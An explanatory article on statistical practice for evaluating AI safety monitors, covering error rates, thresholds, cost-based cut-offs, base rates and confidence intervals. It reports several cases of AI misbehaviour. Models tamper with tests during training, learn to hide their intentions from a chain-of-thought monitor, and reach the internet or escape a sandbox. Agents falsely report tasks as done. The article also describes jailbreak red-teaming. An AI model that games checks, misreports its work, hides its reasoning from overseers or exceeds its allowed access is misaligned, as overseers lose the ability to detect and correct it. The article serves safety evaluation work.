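# Statistical practice for evaluating AI safety monitors: targets, baselines and multiple comparisons

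## What a safety monitor does and how its errors are counted

A safety monitor is an automated check on an AI system in use. It examines users' requests, the system's written reasoning, or the system's actions, and flags whatever looks harmful. Developers use monitors to detect misuse by people, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. They also use monitors to detect misbehaviour by the system itself, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools) breaking out of the environment its operators confined it to.

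Monitors err by passing some harmful cases and flagging some harmless ones. Evaluating a monitor means estimating how often it makes each error, using cases that someone has determined to be harmful or harmless, and judging whether the estimates are good enough to act on. Here, a case is a session, meaning one complete conversation or agent run, unless the text names another unit.

### Kinds of monitor

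The simplest monitor is a static rule, a fixed condition written by hand, such as one that flags any session in which the agent contacts an address outside an approved list. Developers fit a text classifier to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, then use it to rate new text. An activation probe is a small classifier that works on a model's internal states instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because the watched model computes its internal states anyway.

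A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives written instructions together with the session and returns a verdict. It can double the cost of running the system if it is about as capable as the model it monitors.

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, monitored a reasoning model during training on programming tasks. The model had to make a set of tests pass and sometimes tampered with the tests instead. A monitor that read both the model's reasoning and its actions caught far more of the tampering than one that read only the actions. The accompanying paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues adds that the monitor can be weaker than the model it monitors.

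A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every case, then passes some cases to a check that uses more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe classifies the cases it scores very high or very low, and a prompted language model classifies the rest. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the combination had a lower measured error than either part alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

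OpenAI uses a longer chain for its own internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms, and also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. Because of the probes' sensitivity, two kinds of activity skip them and go straight to the reviewer: reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) of the most advanced models, and the company's internal use of Codex, its programming agent.

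### Score, threshold and flag

Most trained monitors produce a score for each session, often a number between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the session looks more harmful. The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags. For a probe, Kramár and colleagues write the rule as

flag the session if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X stands for the model's internal states during the session, f for the calculation that the probe performs on them, b for a constant learned in training, σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ for the threshold. A score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that nine in ten such sessions are harmful. It only places the session above others with lower scores.

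Lowering the threshold can only add flags, some on harmful sessions and some on benign ones, so choosing a threshold means trading missed harmful sessions against false alarms. Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, called an operating point. A static rule has only one operating point, as did the prompted language models in the Gemini study, because they returned a decision without a score.

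The response to a flag varies between deployments. The system may block the session, which stops harm at once but also cuts off an innocent user when the flag is wrong. It may instead pass the session to a human reviewer, which takes a few minutes of that person's time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a case from September 2026 in which a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The mildest response is to record the flag in a log. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes tracking flags across the steps of a training run to notice new kinds of misbehaviour as they emerge. A false alarm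 does far more harm when it disrupts a paying customer's session than when it adds an entry to such a log, so no single error rate suits all monitors.

### The four cells

Suppose a company screens 100,000 agent sessions a week, of which 100 are harmful. Its reviewers can read about 1,000 flagged sessions a week. The company's monitor flags 80% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the benign ones. Every session falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the monitor flags it.

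| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (hits) | 999 (false alarms) | 1,079 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 (misses) | 98,901 (correct passes) | 98,921 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the basic rates are one number in this table divided by another.

| Rate | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate, sensitivity) | share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
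| False-negative rate | share of harmful sessions that it misses | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| False-positive rate | share of benign sessions that it flags | 999 / 99,900 | 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged sessions that are harmful | 80 / 1,079 | 7.4% |
| Prevalence (base rate) | share of all sessions that are harmful | 100 / 100,000 | 0.1% |

The false-positive rate is the 999 false alarms divided by all benign sessions, or 1%. Readers often confuse it with the share of flags that are false, which is the same 999 divided by all flags, or 92.6%. The second figure is so much higher because benign sessions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

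Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor gets right, is a poor measure of its performance for the same reason. It is 98.98% here, but a monitor that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

The 1,079 flags are also more than the reviewers can read. If they read a random 1,000 of them, they will find about 74 of the 80 hits, so the company finds about 74% of the harmful sessions even though the monitor's recall is 80%.

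The table can describe a whole cascade or one of its stages. Suppose a first stage that uses little compute flags 95 of the 100 harmful sessions and 4,995 (5%) of the benign ones. A second stage examines these 5,090 sessions and keeps 80 of the harmful and 999 of the benign. The cascade then has the figures in the table, although neither stage has them alone. If only sessions flagged by the first stage reach the second, improving the second stage cannot raise the cascade's recall above 95%.

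In live traffic the company never sees the complete table. Its reviewers read the flagged sessions, so they can fill in the top row and calculate precision. The 20 misses are among the 98,921 sessions that nobody has read. A random check of the kind OpenAI uses would find few of them. Reviewing 5% of the unflagged sessions means reading 4,946, which would contain one miss on average. Recall is therefore usually measured on a test set, a collection of sessions that experts have labelled in advance, and the result applies to sessions like those in the collection.

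Kramár and colleagues found that monitors' error rates varied widely with the collection of prompts used to measure them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short coding prompts but 14.09% of hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks. One type of probe missed 9.98% of short attack prompts and 87.88% of attacks inside very long prompts. Its recall was therefore about 90% for the short attacks and 12% for those in very long prompts, so anyone who quotes its recall has to specify which attacks they mean.

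### Chance in the measured rates

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different figures. Suppose a company tests its monitor on 100 labelled harmful sessions and it flags 80. With another 100 sessions of the same kind, it might flag 77 or 84, although the monitor has not changed. Sampling error is the difference between the measured rate and the true rate that is due to chance in which sessions were sampled. It tends to shrink as the sample grows.

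A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate, calculated so that if the test were repeated many times with fresh samples, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true rate. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 test sessions, one common method gives an interval from about 71% to 87%. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling. If the test sessions are easier to recognise than real attacks, the measured rate will tend to overstate how often the monitor catches them, and the interval does not correct for that.

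The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect to find, for example that a new monitor is no better than the old one. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the old monitor's recall is 70% and the new monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful test sessions. If the new monitor's true recall were also 70%, it would flag 80 or more of the 100 sessions with a probability of about 0.016, which is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

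A p-value of 0.016 is calculated by assuming that the new monitor is no better, so it does not mean there is a 1.6% chance that this assumption is true. A small p-value also does not show that the improvement is large, because with enough test sessions, a gain of half a percentage point would produce one.

### Training, calibration and test data

These calculations assume that the test sessions were not used to build the monitor. Developers therefore divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the monitor to the training data, use the calibration set (which many papers call the validation set) to set the threshold and choose between versions, and report error rates from the test data.

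Training data cannot serve as a test because a monitor can pick up peculiarities of the examples it was fitted to, such as one author's phrasing, and then do worse on other data. The calibration set also has to be separate from the test set, because the threshold is fitted to it. Suppose the company wants a false-positive rate of 1% and has 1,000 benign sessions. It sorts them by score and sets the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest, so that the monitor flags exactly ten. The false-positive rate on those sessions is then 1% by construction, however good or bad the monitor is. Only new benign sessions can show whether the threshold keeps the rate at 1%, and 1,000 of them may well produce 6 flags or 15.

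Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one of the three parts. They built their jailbreak test cases (attacks reworded or padded to slip past safeguards) from attack prompts already in the test part, which kept disguised copies of training prompts out of the test. They also made the parts differ in kind. For ordinary harmless traffic, none of the calibration prompts involved coding and all of the test prompts did, so a threshold that suited only the calibration data would perform poorly on the test.

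Their account also shows what the separation prevents. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the calibration data. They later found that the best of the 100 on the test data was often much better than the one they had kept. Reporting that version would have lowered the published error, but nobody could have picked it out without knowing the test answers.

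### The monitor and the model it watches

Evaluating a monitor differs from evaluating the model it monitors, although both evaluations may use the same sessions. An evaluation of the model measures how often it misbehaves, which corresponds to the column totals in the company's table. An evaluation of the monitor takes the misbehaviour as given and measures what share of it the monitor flags. OpenAI evaluated its new monitoring this way by replaying the recorded activity of agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Business Today reports that in the replay the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test measures recall on a single incident that the developers already knew about.

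Flag counts from live use depend on both the model's behavior and the monitor's accuracy. If the company's monitor produces 700 flags next week instead of 1,079, the model may be behaving better, the users may have brought different work, or the monitor may be missing more. OpenAI notes the same limitation in its own production data, which depend on the tasks models happen to encounter and the failures the monitors can detect.

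An experiment in OpenAI's 2025 publication shows that a falling flag count can be badly misleading. The researchers gave a model a lower reward during training whenever its written reasoning triggered the chain-of-thought monitor, which in this experiment was given the reasoning but not the actions. The model kept cheating, though less often than a model trained without the penalty. The monitor detected almost none of the remaining cheating, so the flag count alone would have suggested that the problem had almost disappeared.

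Here the model had learned to keep its intentions out of the text that the monitor read; the monitor's instructions were not at fault. Recall thus depends on the watched model as well as on the monitor, and a figure measured on one model may not hold for its successor. OpenAI calls the model's contribution monitorability, defined in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose a metric and a suite of evaluations so that developers can track monitorability from one model to the next.

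## Why targets are set for false positives, recall and precision

A monitor that flags every session has 100% recall, but each flag takes up a reviewer's time or leads to a refused request, and when harm is rare, nearly all the flagged sessions are benign. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at which the monitor reached it. Developers set targets that account for both rates, either by fixing one and improving the other or by weighting each kind of error and minimizing the weighted total.

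*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how a score can mislead when it penalizes false alarms too little. The benchmark contains 1,000 agent runs, half of which end in an unethical act, and the monitor has to predict the ending from the harmless-looking steps before it. The benchmark scores monitors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Flagging every run gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, so it probably flagged everything. It still outscored a larger model from the same family, which averaged 0.510, and three purpose-built safety classifiers, which averaged between 0.175 and 0.261.

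Stating both recall and the false positive rate exposes a monitor that achieves high recall by flagging most runs. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue partway through a task, includes a set of static rules with a recall of 86%, but the rules also flag 78% of the benign runs. A prompted language model on the same benchmark flags 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the benign ones.

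According to *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), false positives can cause needless interventions and overload the people who oversee the system. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) report in *TWGuard* that, in their own deployments at a Taiwanese telecoms company, false positives can spoil the service for users and raise maintenance costs.

A limit on false positives is just as inadequate by itself, since a monitor that never flags anything always meets it. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which tests early warnings of agent failure, set its thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. In 25 of its 48 test runs, the monitor raised no alerts, so it met the limit without catching any failures.

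### A budget for false positives

One kind of target is the highest recall possible at or below a fixed false-positive rate. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the two people who solved the general problem. Their solution uses the likelihood ratio, which is the share of harmful sessions that get a given score divided by the share of benign sessions that get it. A ratio of 30 means the score is 30 times as common among harmful sessions as among benign ones.

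Suppose the monitor of the company with 100,000 weekly sessions sorts them into four bands by score.

| Score band | Harmful sessions | Benign sessions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 (50%) | 50 (0.05%) | 1,000 |
| High | 30 (30%) | 949 (0.95%) | 32 |
| Middle | 15 (15%) | 3,996 (4%) | 3.75 |
| Low | 5 (5%) | 94,905 (95%) | 0.05 |

A company that limits its false-positive rate to 1% should first flag the score bands with the most harmful sessions per benign one. Flagging the highest band adds 0.05 percentage points to the false-positive rate and 50 points to recall. Flagging the high band adds the remaining 0.95 points and another 30 points of recall, which gives the same 80% recall as before. No other way of flagging sessions by these scores does better within the 1% limit, because any change would replace sessions with a higher ratio of harmful to benign with sessions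 with a lower one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is to flag everything above a likelihood-ratio threshold, set so that the false-positive rate exactly equals the limit.

If a monitor's score always rises with the likelihood ratio, an ordinary threshold on the score is enough. The lemma is more useful when a developer has to combine several monitors. The forum post *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* considers an activation probe, which costs almost nothing, and a black-box monitor, which reads only the model's output and costs $1 a call. Auditing a flagged output costs $20, and the developer can spend an average of $1 per benign output. The probe runs on every output, and the black-box monitor runs only on those with middling probe scores, which include 19.6% of benign outputs. That leaves about $0.80 per benign output for audits, enough to audit 4% of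 them. Setting the likelihood-ratio threshold to spend all of that gives a recall of 93.7%.

In this example, the 4% follows from prices and a budget. The post counts only spending on benign outputs, on the grounds that misaligned outputs are rare and false positives account for much of the running cost. A commenter objected that the likelihood ratios come from a particular set of data and may be wrong for new traffic or for a model that adapts to being monitored. The reply was that estimating the ratios more smoothly removes the odd-looking parts of the rule and lowers recall only from 93.79% to 93.19%. This addresses noisy estimates but not a model that adapts, since both recall figures come from the data used to fit the rule.

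Some developers limit the total number of flags instead. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests detectors for agents that wrongly report a task as done. When its best detector flags 10% of all runs, it catches 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags are correct. When it flags 5%, it catches 51%. The strongest language-model judge catches 13% when flagging 10% of runs and 6% when flagging 5%. A limit on total flags reflects how many reviewers have time to read, and when harm is rare it is almost equivalent to a false-positive budget. If 80 of the 1,000 flags that the company's reviewers can read are correct, the other 920 are false alarms, which is a false-positive rate of 0.92%.

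### The lowest total cost

The other form of target assigns a cost to each type of error and minimises the total. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss and π the prevalence of harmful sessions. Correct decisions are assumed to have zero cost. Let h(s) be the share of harmful sessions that receive score s, and b(s) the share of benign sessions that do.

Passing all sessions with score s costs π × h(s) × C_miss, because the harmful ones among them become misses. Flagging them all costs (1 − π) × b(s) × C_FA. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

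π × h(s) × C_miss > (1 − π) × b(s) × C_FA

and rearranging gives the rule

flag if h(s) / b(s) > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

The left side is again the likelihood ratio, so both forms of target lead to the same kind of monitor and differ only in how they set the cut-off.

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the last factor is 0.999 / 0.001 = 999. If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag only scores that are at least 999 times as common among harmful sessions as among harmless ones. A session with such a score is at least as likely to be harmful as harmless. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to about 10, and the company should flag the highest and high bands. The next table gives the weekly loss from each choice, with one false alarm as the unit.

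| Bands flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Highest | 50% | 0.05% | 100 | **550** | 5,050 | 50,050 |
| Highest and high | 80% | 1% | 1,079 | 1,199 | **2,999** | 20,999 |
| All but low | 95% | 5% | 5,090 | 5,045 | 5,495 | **9,995** |
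| All | 100% | 100% | 100,000 | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor at 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is worse than no monitor. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the company should be flagging 5,090 sessions a week. That is five times what its reviewers can read, which is a reason to hire more reviewers or add another automated check between the monitor and the reviewers.

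Any false-positive budget implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody has stated it. The company's 1% is the best of these options only if a miss is between about 32 and 266 times as bad as a false alarm. In the example with the $20 audits, the cut-off was a log likelihood ratio of −0.32, or a ratio of about 0.73 if the logarithm is natural. If one output in a thousand were misaligned, that cut-off would be right for a miss costing about $27,500.

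The cost form is more complete, but it requires the developer to know the prevalence and how much harm a miss does. For the gravest harms, such as help with a biological weapon, neither is known to within a factor of ten. A developer knows how many flags its staff can read and roughly how many refusals its customers will tolerate, which is a good practical reason to prefer a budget. Some evaluations, such as the Gemini probe study, compromise by using a weighted sum of the two error rates.

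### Precision and the base rate

The company's reviewers care most about precision, because it determines how much of their work is wasted. Precision follows from recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence π:

precision = r × π / (r × π + f × (1 − π))

Precision is the share of all sessions that are harmful and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged. For the company this is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%. On a test set in which half the sessions are harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.005), or 98.8%. For the monitor to reach 50% precision in live use at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%, which would reduce false alarms from 999 a week to 80.

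Published precision figures need the same conversion. *StepShield* calculates precision on its own test set, where 8.1% of runs are rogue, a rate it treats as realistic. The language-model judge has a precision of about 60%, and the static rules have 8.9%, which is hardly better than picking runs at random. At the company's rate of 0.1%, the judge's precision would be 1.7%.

Chu and colleagues tested safety classifiers on Taiwanese prompts, 20% of them unsafe. One classifier, Llama Guard 3, had a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 56.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. In their full collection, 7.18% of the prompts are unsafe, a share they describe as natural. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision at that share would be about 63%. Even 7.18% is probably too high for a chatbot, because few of the 1,302 unsafe prompts came from chatbot conversations. The researchers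 generated 633 with a language model and took 621 from the titles of forum posts. The other 48 came from conversations with a real assistant, where they made up 0.23% of about 21,000 distinct prompts. The true share may be higher, since people labelled only the prompts that an automated screen had picked out. At 0.23%, the classifier's precision would be about 5%.

The same problem arises in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Intrusions then account for 2 records in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion record needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only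 from 66% to 58%, while raising its false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces the share to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits the performance of such a system. Several detectors whose published results he examined had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the conclusion also depends on an assumption about people. Axelsson assumed that operators stop trusting a system when half its alarms are false. He based this on research on power stations, mills and ships, and acknowledged that no one had run the experiment in computer security. His base rate was also an informed guess. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* accepts the base-rate problem and proposes responding to alarms with "waiting-time policies", because acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms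 makes the detector useless. For AI monitors, the assumption about operators matters only where people read the flags. An automated second stage can go through thousands of mostly false flags, and the objection to using one is the cost of computing.

Whether AI monitors face base rates as low as Axelsson's depends largely on what counts as harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions and counted any breakdown that led the developer to correct the agent or push back. It found 16,118 such episodes, about 78 per 100 sessions. Most were minor, since 90.5% wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. The rest come to about 7 per 100 sessions, but that figure is uncertain because the severity labels matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time.

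OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents suggests a far lower rate of serious misbehaviour. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The alert rate was therefore at most about one in 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher.

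The monitor would have a precision of 86% if 7% of the company's sessions were harmful, but 0.8% if one in 10,000 were. The share of sessions that count as harmful depends on how the developer defines harm, so a precision target means little without that definition.

### A budget in production

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an example of monitors that operate under a strict budget. They block jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples written to a set of rules, the "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version. An activation probe scores every exchange between user and model. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the system decides based on a weighted combination of the two scores.

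From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this version in shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on the verdicts. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a language model, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

The 0.05% refusal rate is a share of all traffic, and nobody labelled the refused exchanges as harmful or benign. If harmful requests are rare, the false-positive rate can be no higher than about 0.05%, but precision could have any value. The paper compares the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% reported for an earlier system, but its own table gives 0.073% for the last generation and 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate designs, both slightly lower than the final system's rate. The final system's main gain is in compute overhead, which is 3.5% of the last generation's.

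To measure recall, the researchers had to rely on attacks by hired testers, which do not give a rate that would hold for real attackers. In roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours, the testers found one serious vulnerability, a strategy that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, although one discovery is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

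The two stages of such a system need different targets. A miss at the first stage is final, while a false alarm there uses only a little computing, so the likelihood-ratio rule gives a low cut-off and high recall. A false alarm at the last stage leads to a user being refused or takes up a reviewer's time, so the cut-off must be higher. In an earlier version of the cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of the traffic to the second stage. They set the second threshold so that the language model, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

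The first stage also raises the prevalence of harmful sessions, which makes the last stage's task easier. In the company's cascade, 95 of the 5,090 sessions that reach the second check are harmful, or 1.9%, compared with 0.1% of the original traffic. The factor (1 − π) / π drops from 999 to about 53. The second check can therefore act on much weaker additional evidence, provided that it uses information the first did not. If both make the same mistakes, the second will also flag the benign sessions that the first flagged wrongly. Cunningham and colleagues found that two language models' scores agreed with each other more closely than their probe's scores agreed with the larger model's. They also found that combining the probe with a language model gave better protection than combining the two language models.

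Tang and colleagues used the same division of labour in research. A language model first extracted 29,896 possible episodes of misalignment from their coding sessions. A second pass checked whether the quoted evidence supported each episode and kept 53.9%. Experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and found 93% to be genuine. The first pass produced many false positives even though the researchers had instructed it to prefer precision over recall, often because the model flagged behaviour as improper when the developer had not complained.

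### The 1% and 5% conventions

Many evaluations report recall at a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%, but neither number follows from the cost rule. The 5% may be a habit carried over from significance testing, where it is the customary significance level. The false-positive rate is the significance level of a test whose null hypothesis is that the session is benign. At a rate of 1%, a firm with 10,000 benign sessions a week gets about 100 false alarms, and a firm with ten million gets about 100,000. Developers who work from their actual constraints arrive at other values, such as the 4% derived from the price of audits or the 0.1% on WildChat, and *PrefixGuard* used 10%.

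The conventions are useful because monitors are hard to rank unless they share an operating point. Chu and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on data with few unsafe prompts and another on data with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. The balanced version had a recall of 96.2% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and the other had 94.0% and 0.2%. Their F1 scores are almost identical. On the company's traffic, the balanced version would catch two more harmful sessions a week and raise about 700 more false alarms, so the choice depends entirely on how serious a miss is. If both versions had been set to the same false-positive rate, it would have been easy to see which caught more. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat and then compared how many of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts got through.

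Monitors can be compared at any shared false positive rate, so the need for a shared rate does not justify 1% or 5% as a standard for deployment. A ranking at 5% may not hold at 0.1%, because one monitor may catch more of the obvious attacks at a strict threshold while another overtakes it once the threshold is loose enough to include doubtful cases. If 0.1% of a company's sessions are attacks, fewer than 2% of flags are correct at a 5% false positive rate, even with 95% recall. Monitors with the same false positive rate on one set of benign sessions may also have different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, although each flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

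A table of results can reasonably include extra columns for recall at the conventional false-positive rates. An evaluation meant to support a deployment must also report recall at the false-positive rate that the deployment can tolerate.

### When a precision target misleads

Precision is a convenient target because reviewers can calculate it from the flags they read anyway, but it depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Suppose the company's model improves and only 10 sessions a week are harmful instead of 100. The same monitor now produces 8 hits and about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision falls from 7.4% to 0.8%. A manager who watches only precision will conclude that the monitor has broken. During a wave of attacks with 1,000 harmful sessions a week, the monitor's precision would be 45%, and the manager would think it was doing well even though it was missing 200 harmful sessions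 a week.

To keep precision at 7.4% or more in the quiet weeks, the company has to raise the threshold until it flags only the highest band. It then catches 5 of the 10 harmful sessions instead of 8. That may be the right decision, since the cost rule also raises the threshold when harm becomes rarer. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the cost rule would also flag only the highest band, but if a miss is as bad as 1,000, it would keep flagging the high band too. The precision target gives the same threshold in both cases because it ignores how bad a miss is. This matters most when the remaining harm is worse than the harm that disappeared, for instance when users stop making crude requests but a few capable attackers carry on.

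A precision target also misleads when false alarms do little damage. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examines monitors that flag doubtful steps in a model's reasoning and prompt the model to think again, which may fix a mistake or spoil a sound derivation. The paper calculates the break-even precision, above which flagging raises the number of right answers. If a correct flag gains G on average and a wrong one loses L, the break-even precision is L / (L + G). This value varied widely between models and settings. In some cases, more than 70% of a monitor's flags could be wrong and it would still do more good than harm. A false alarm in this setting uses a little extra computing and occasionally causes a wrong answer. A monitor that locks customers out of their accounts would need a far higher precision. *From Confident Closing to Silent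 Failure* similarly considers its detector, half of whose flags are wrong, good enough to choose runs for human review but not to act alone.

Precision is an average over all flags, but the choice of threshold depends on what share of the sessions near it are harmful. The company's 7.4% precision combines 50% in the highest band with 3% in the high band. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, flagging a band is worthwhile when more than about 1% of its sessions are harmful. The high band is therefore worth reviewing even though it lowers overall precision, but the middle band is not, because only 0.4% of its sessions are harmful.

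## How uncertain a measured rate is

A company with a false-positive budget of 1% can only estimate from a test set whether its monitor stays within that budget. Each measured rate is a count out of n cases. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 harmful test sessions, the count is 80 and n is 100. How far the measured rate may be from the true rate depends on the count, on n, and on whether the cases are independent.

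### Intervals for a single rate

The textbook interval uses the normal approximation. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped curve, whose spread is the standard error. For a measured rate p, the standard error and the 95% interval are

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

p ± 1.96 × SE

For a measured rate of 80 out of 100, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. The advice to report such error bars for language models goes back to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller observed that developers usually print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

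The approximation fails near 0% and 100%. At 98 of 100, the interval extends above 100%, to 100.7%. At 100 of 100, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 100 sessions can't prove that a monitor is perfect. Suppose a monitor's true false-positive rate is 1% and the company tests it on 100 benign sessions. In 37% of such tests, the monitor raises no false alarms, so the interval is 0% to 0% and excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

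The fault lies in calculating the standard error from the measured rate, which may itself be far off. The Wilson interval uses each candidate true rate q instead, and keeps every q for which

|p − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q) / n)

Solving for q gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a measured rate of 80 out of 100, the middle of the interval is 78.9% and the half-width is 7.8 points, so the interval runs from 71.1% to 86.7%.

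The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which the probability of 80 or more flags is 2.5%, and its upper end is the true rate at which the probability of 80 or fewer is 2.5%.

| Flagged, of 100 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 70.8% to 87.3% |
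| 98 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |

A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It usually does so more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary. Wilson intervals come closer to 95% on average but fall somewhat below it for some true rates. Either is adequate for a monitor, but Clopper–Pearson's guarantee is worth the extra width when a deployment decision depends on one end of the interval.

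These intervals are wide enough to matter in practice. If the company's monitor flags 10 of 1,000 benign test sessions, the Wilson interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.54% to 1.83%. With 99,900 benign sessions a week, that is about 540 to 1,830 false alarms, and reviewers can read only 1,000 flags. Even if recall were known to be exactly 80%, precision could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many sessions.

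Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the normal approximation more generally. The approximation requires many independent results, which they argue language-model evaluations rarely provide, because questions are related and benchmarks are becoming smaller and more specialised. It also does not apply to F1, which is not an average over cases. They found Bayesian credible intervals and better-suited classical methods much more reliable. A Bayesian interval starts from a judgement of how plausible each possible rate was before the test and updates it with the results. If every rate was judged equally plausible beforehand, a result of 80 out of 100 gives almost the same interval as Wilson's method.

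Miller did require a large number of questions, so the dispute is mostly about how often that condition holds. The full title of the criticism puts the limit at "a few hundred datapoints". Even that is too low for false-positive rates, where the expected number of errors matters more than n. A test on 1,000 benign sessions at a true rate of 0.1% fails in the same way as the test on 100 sessions at 1%, because both produce one false alarm on average.

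### When the monitor makes no errors

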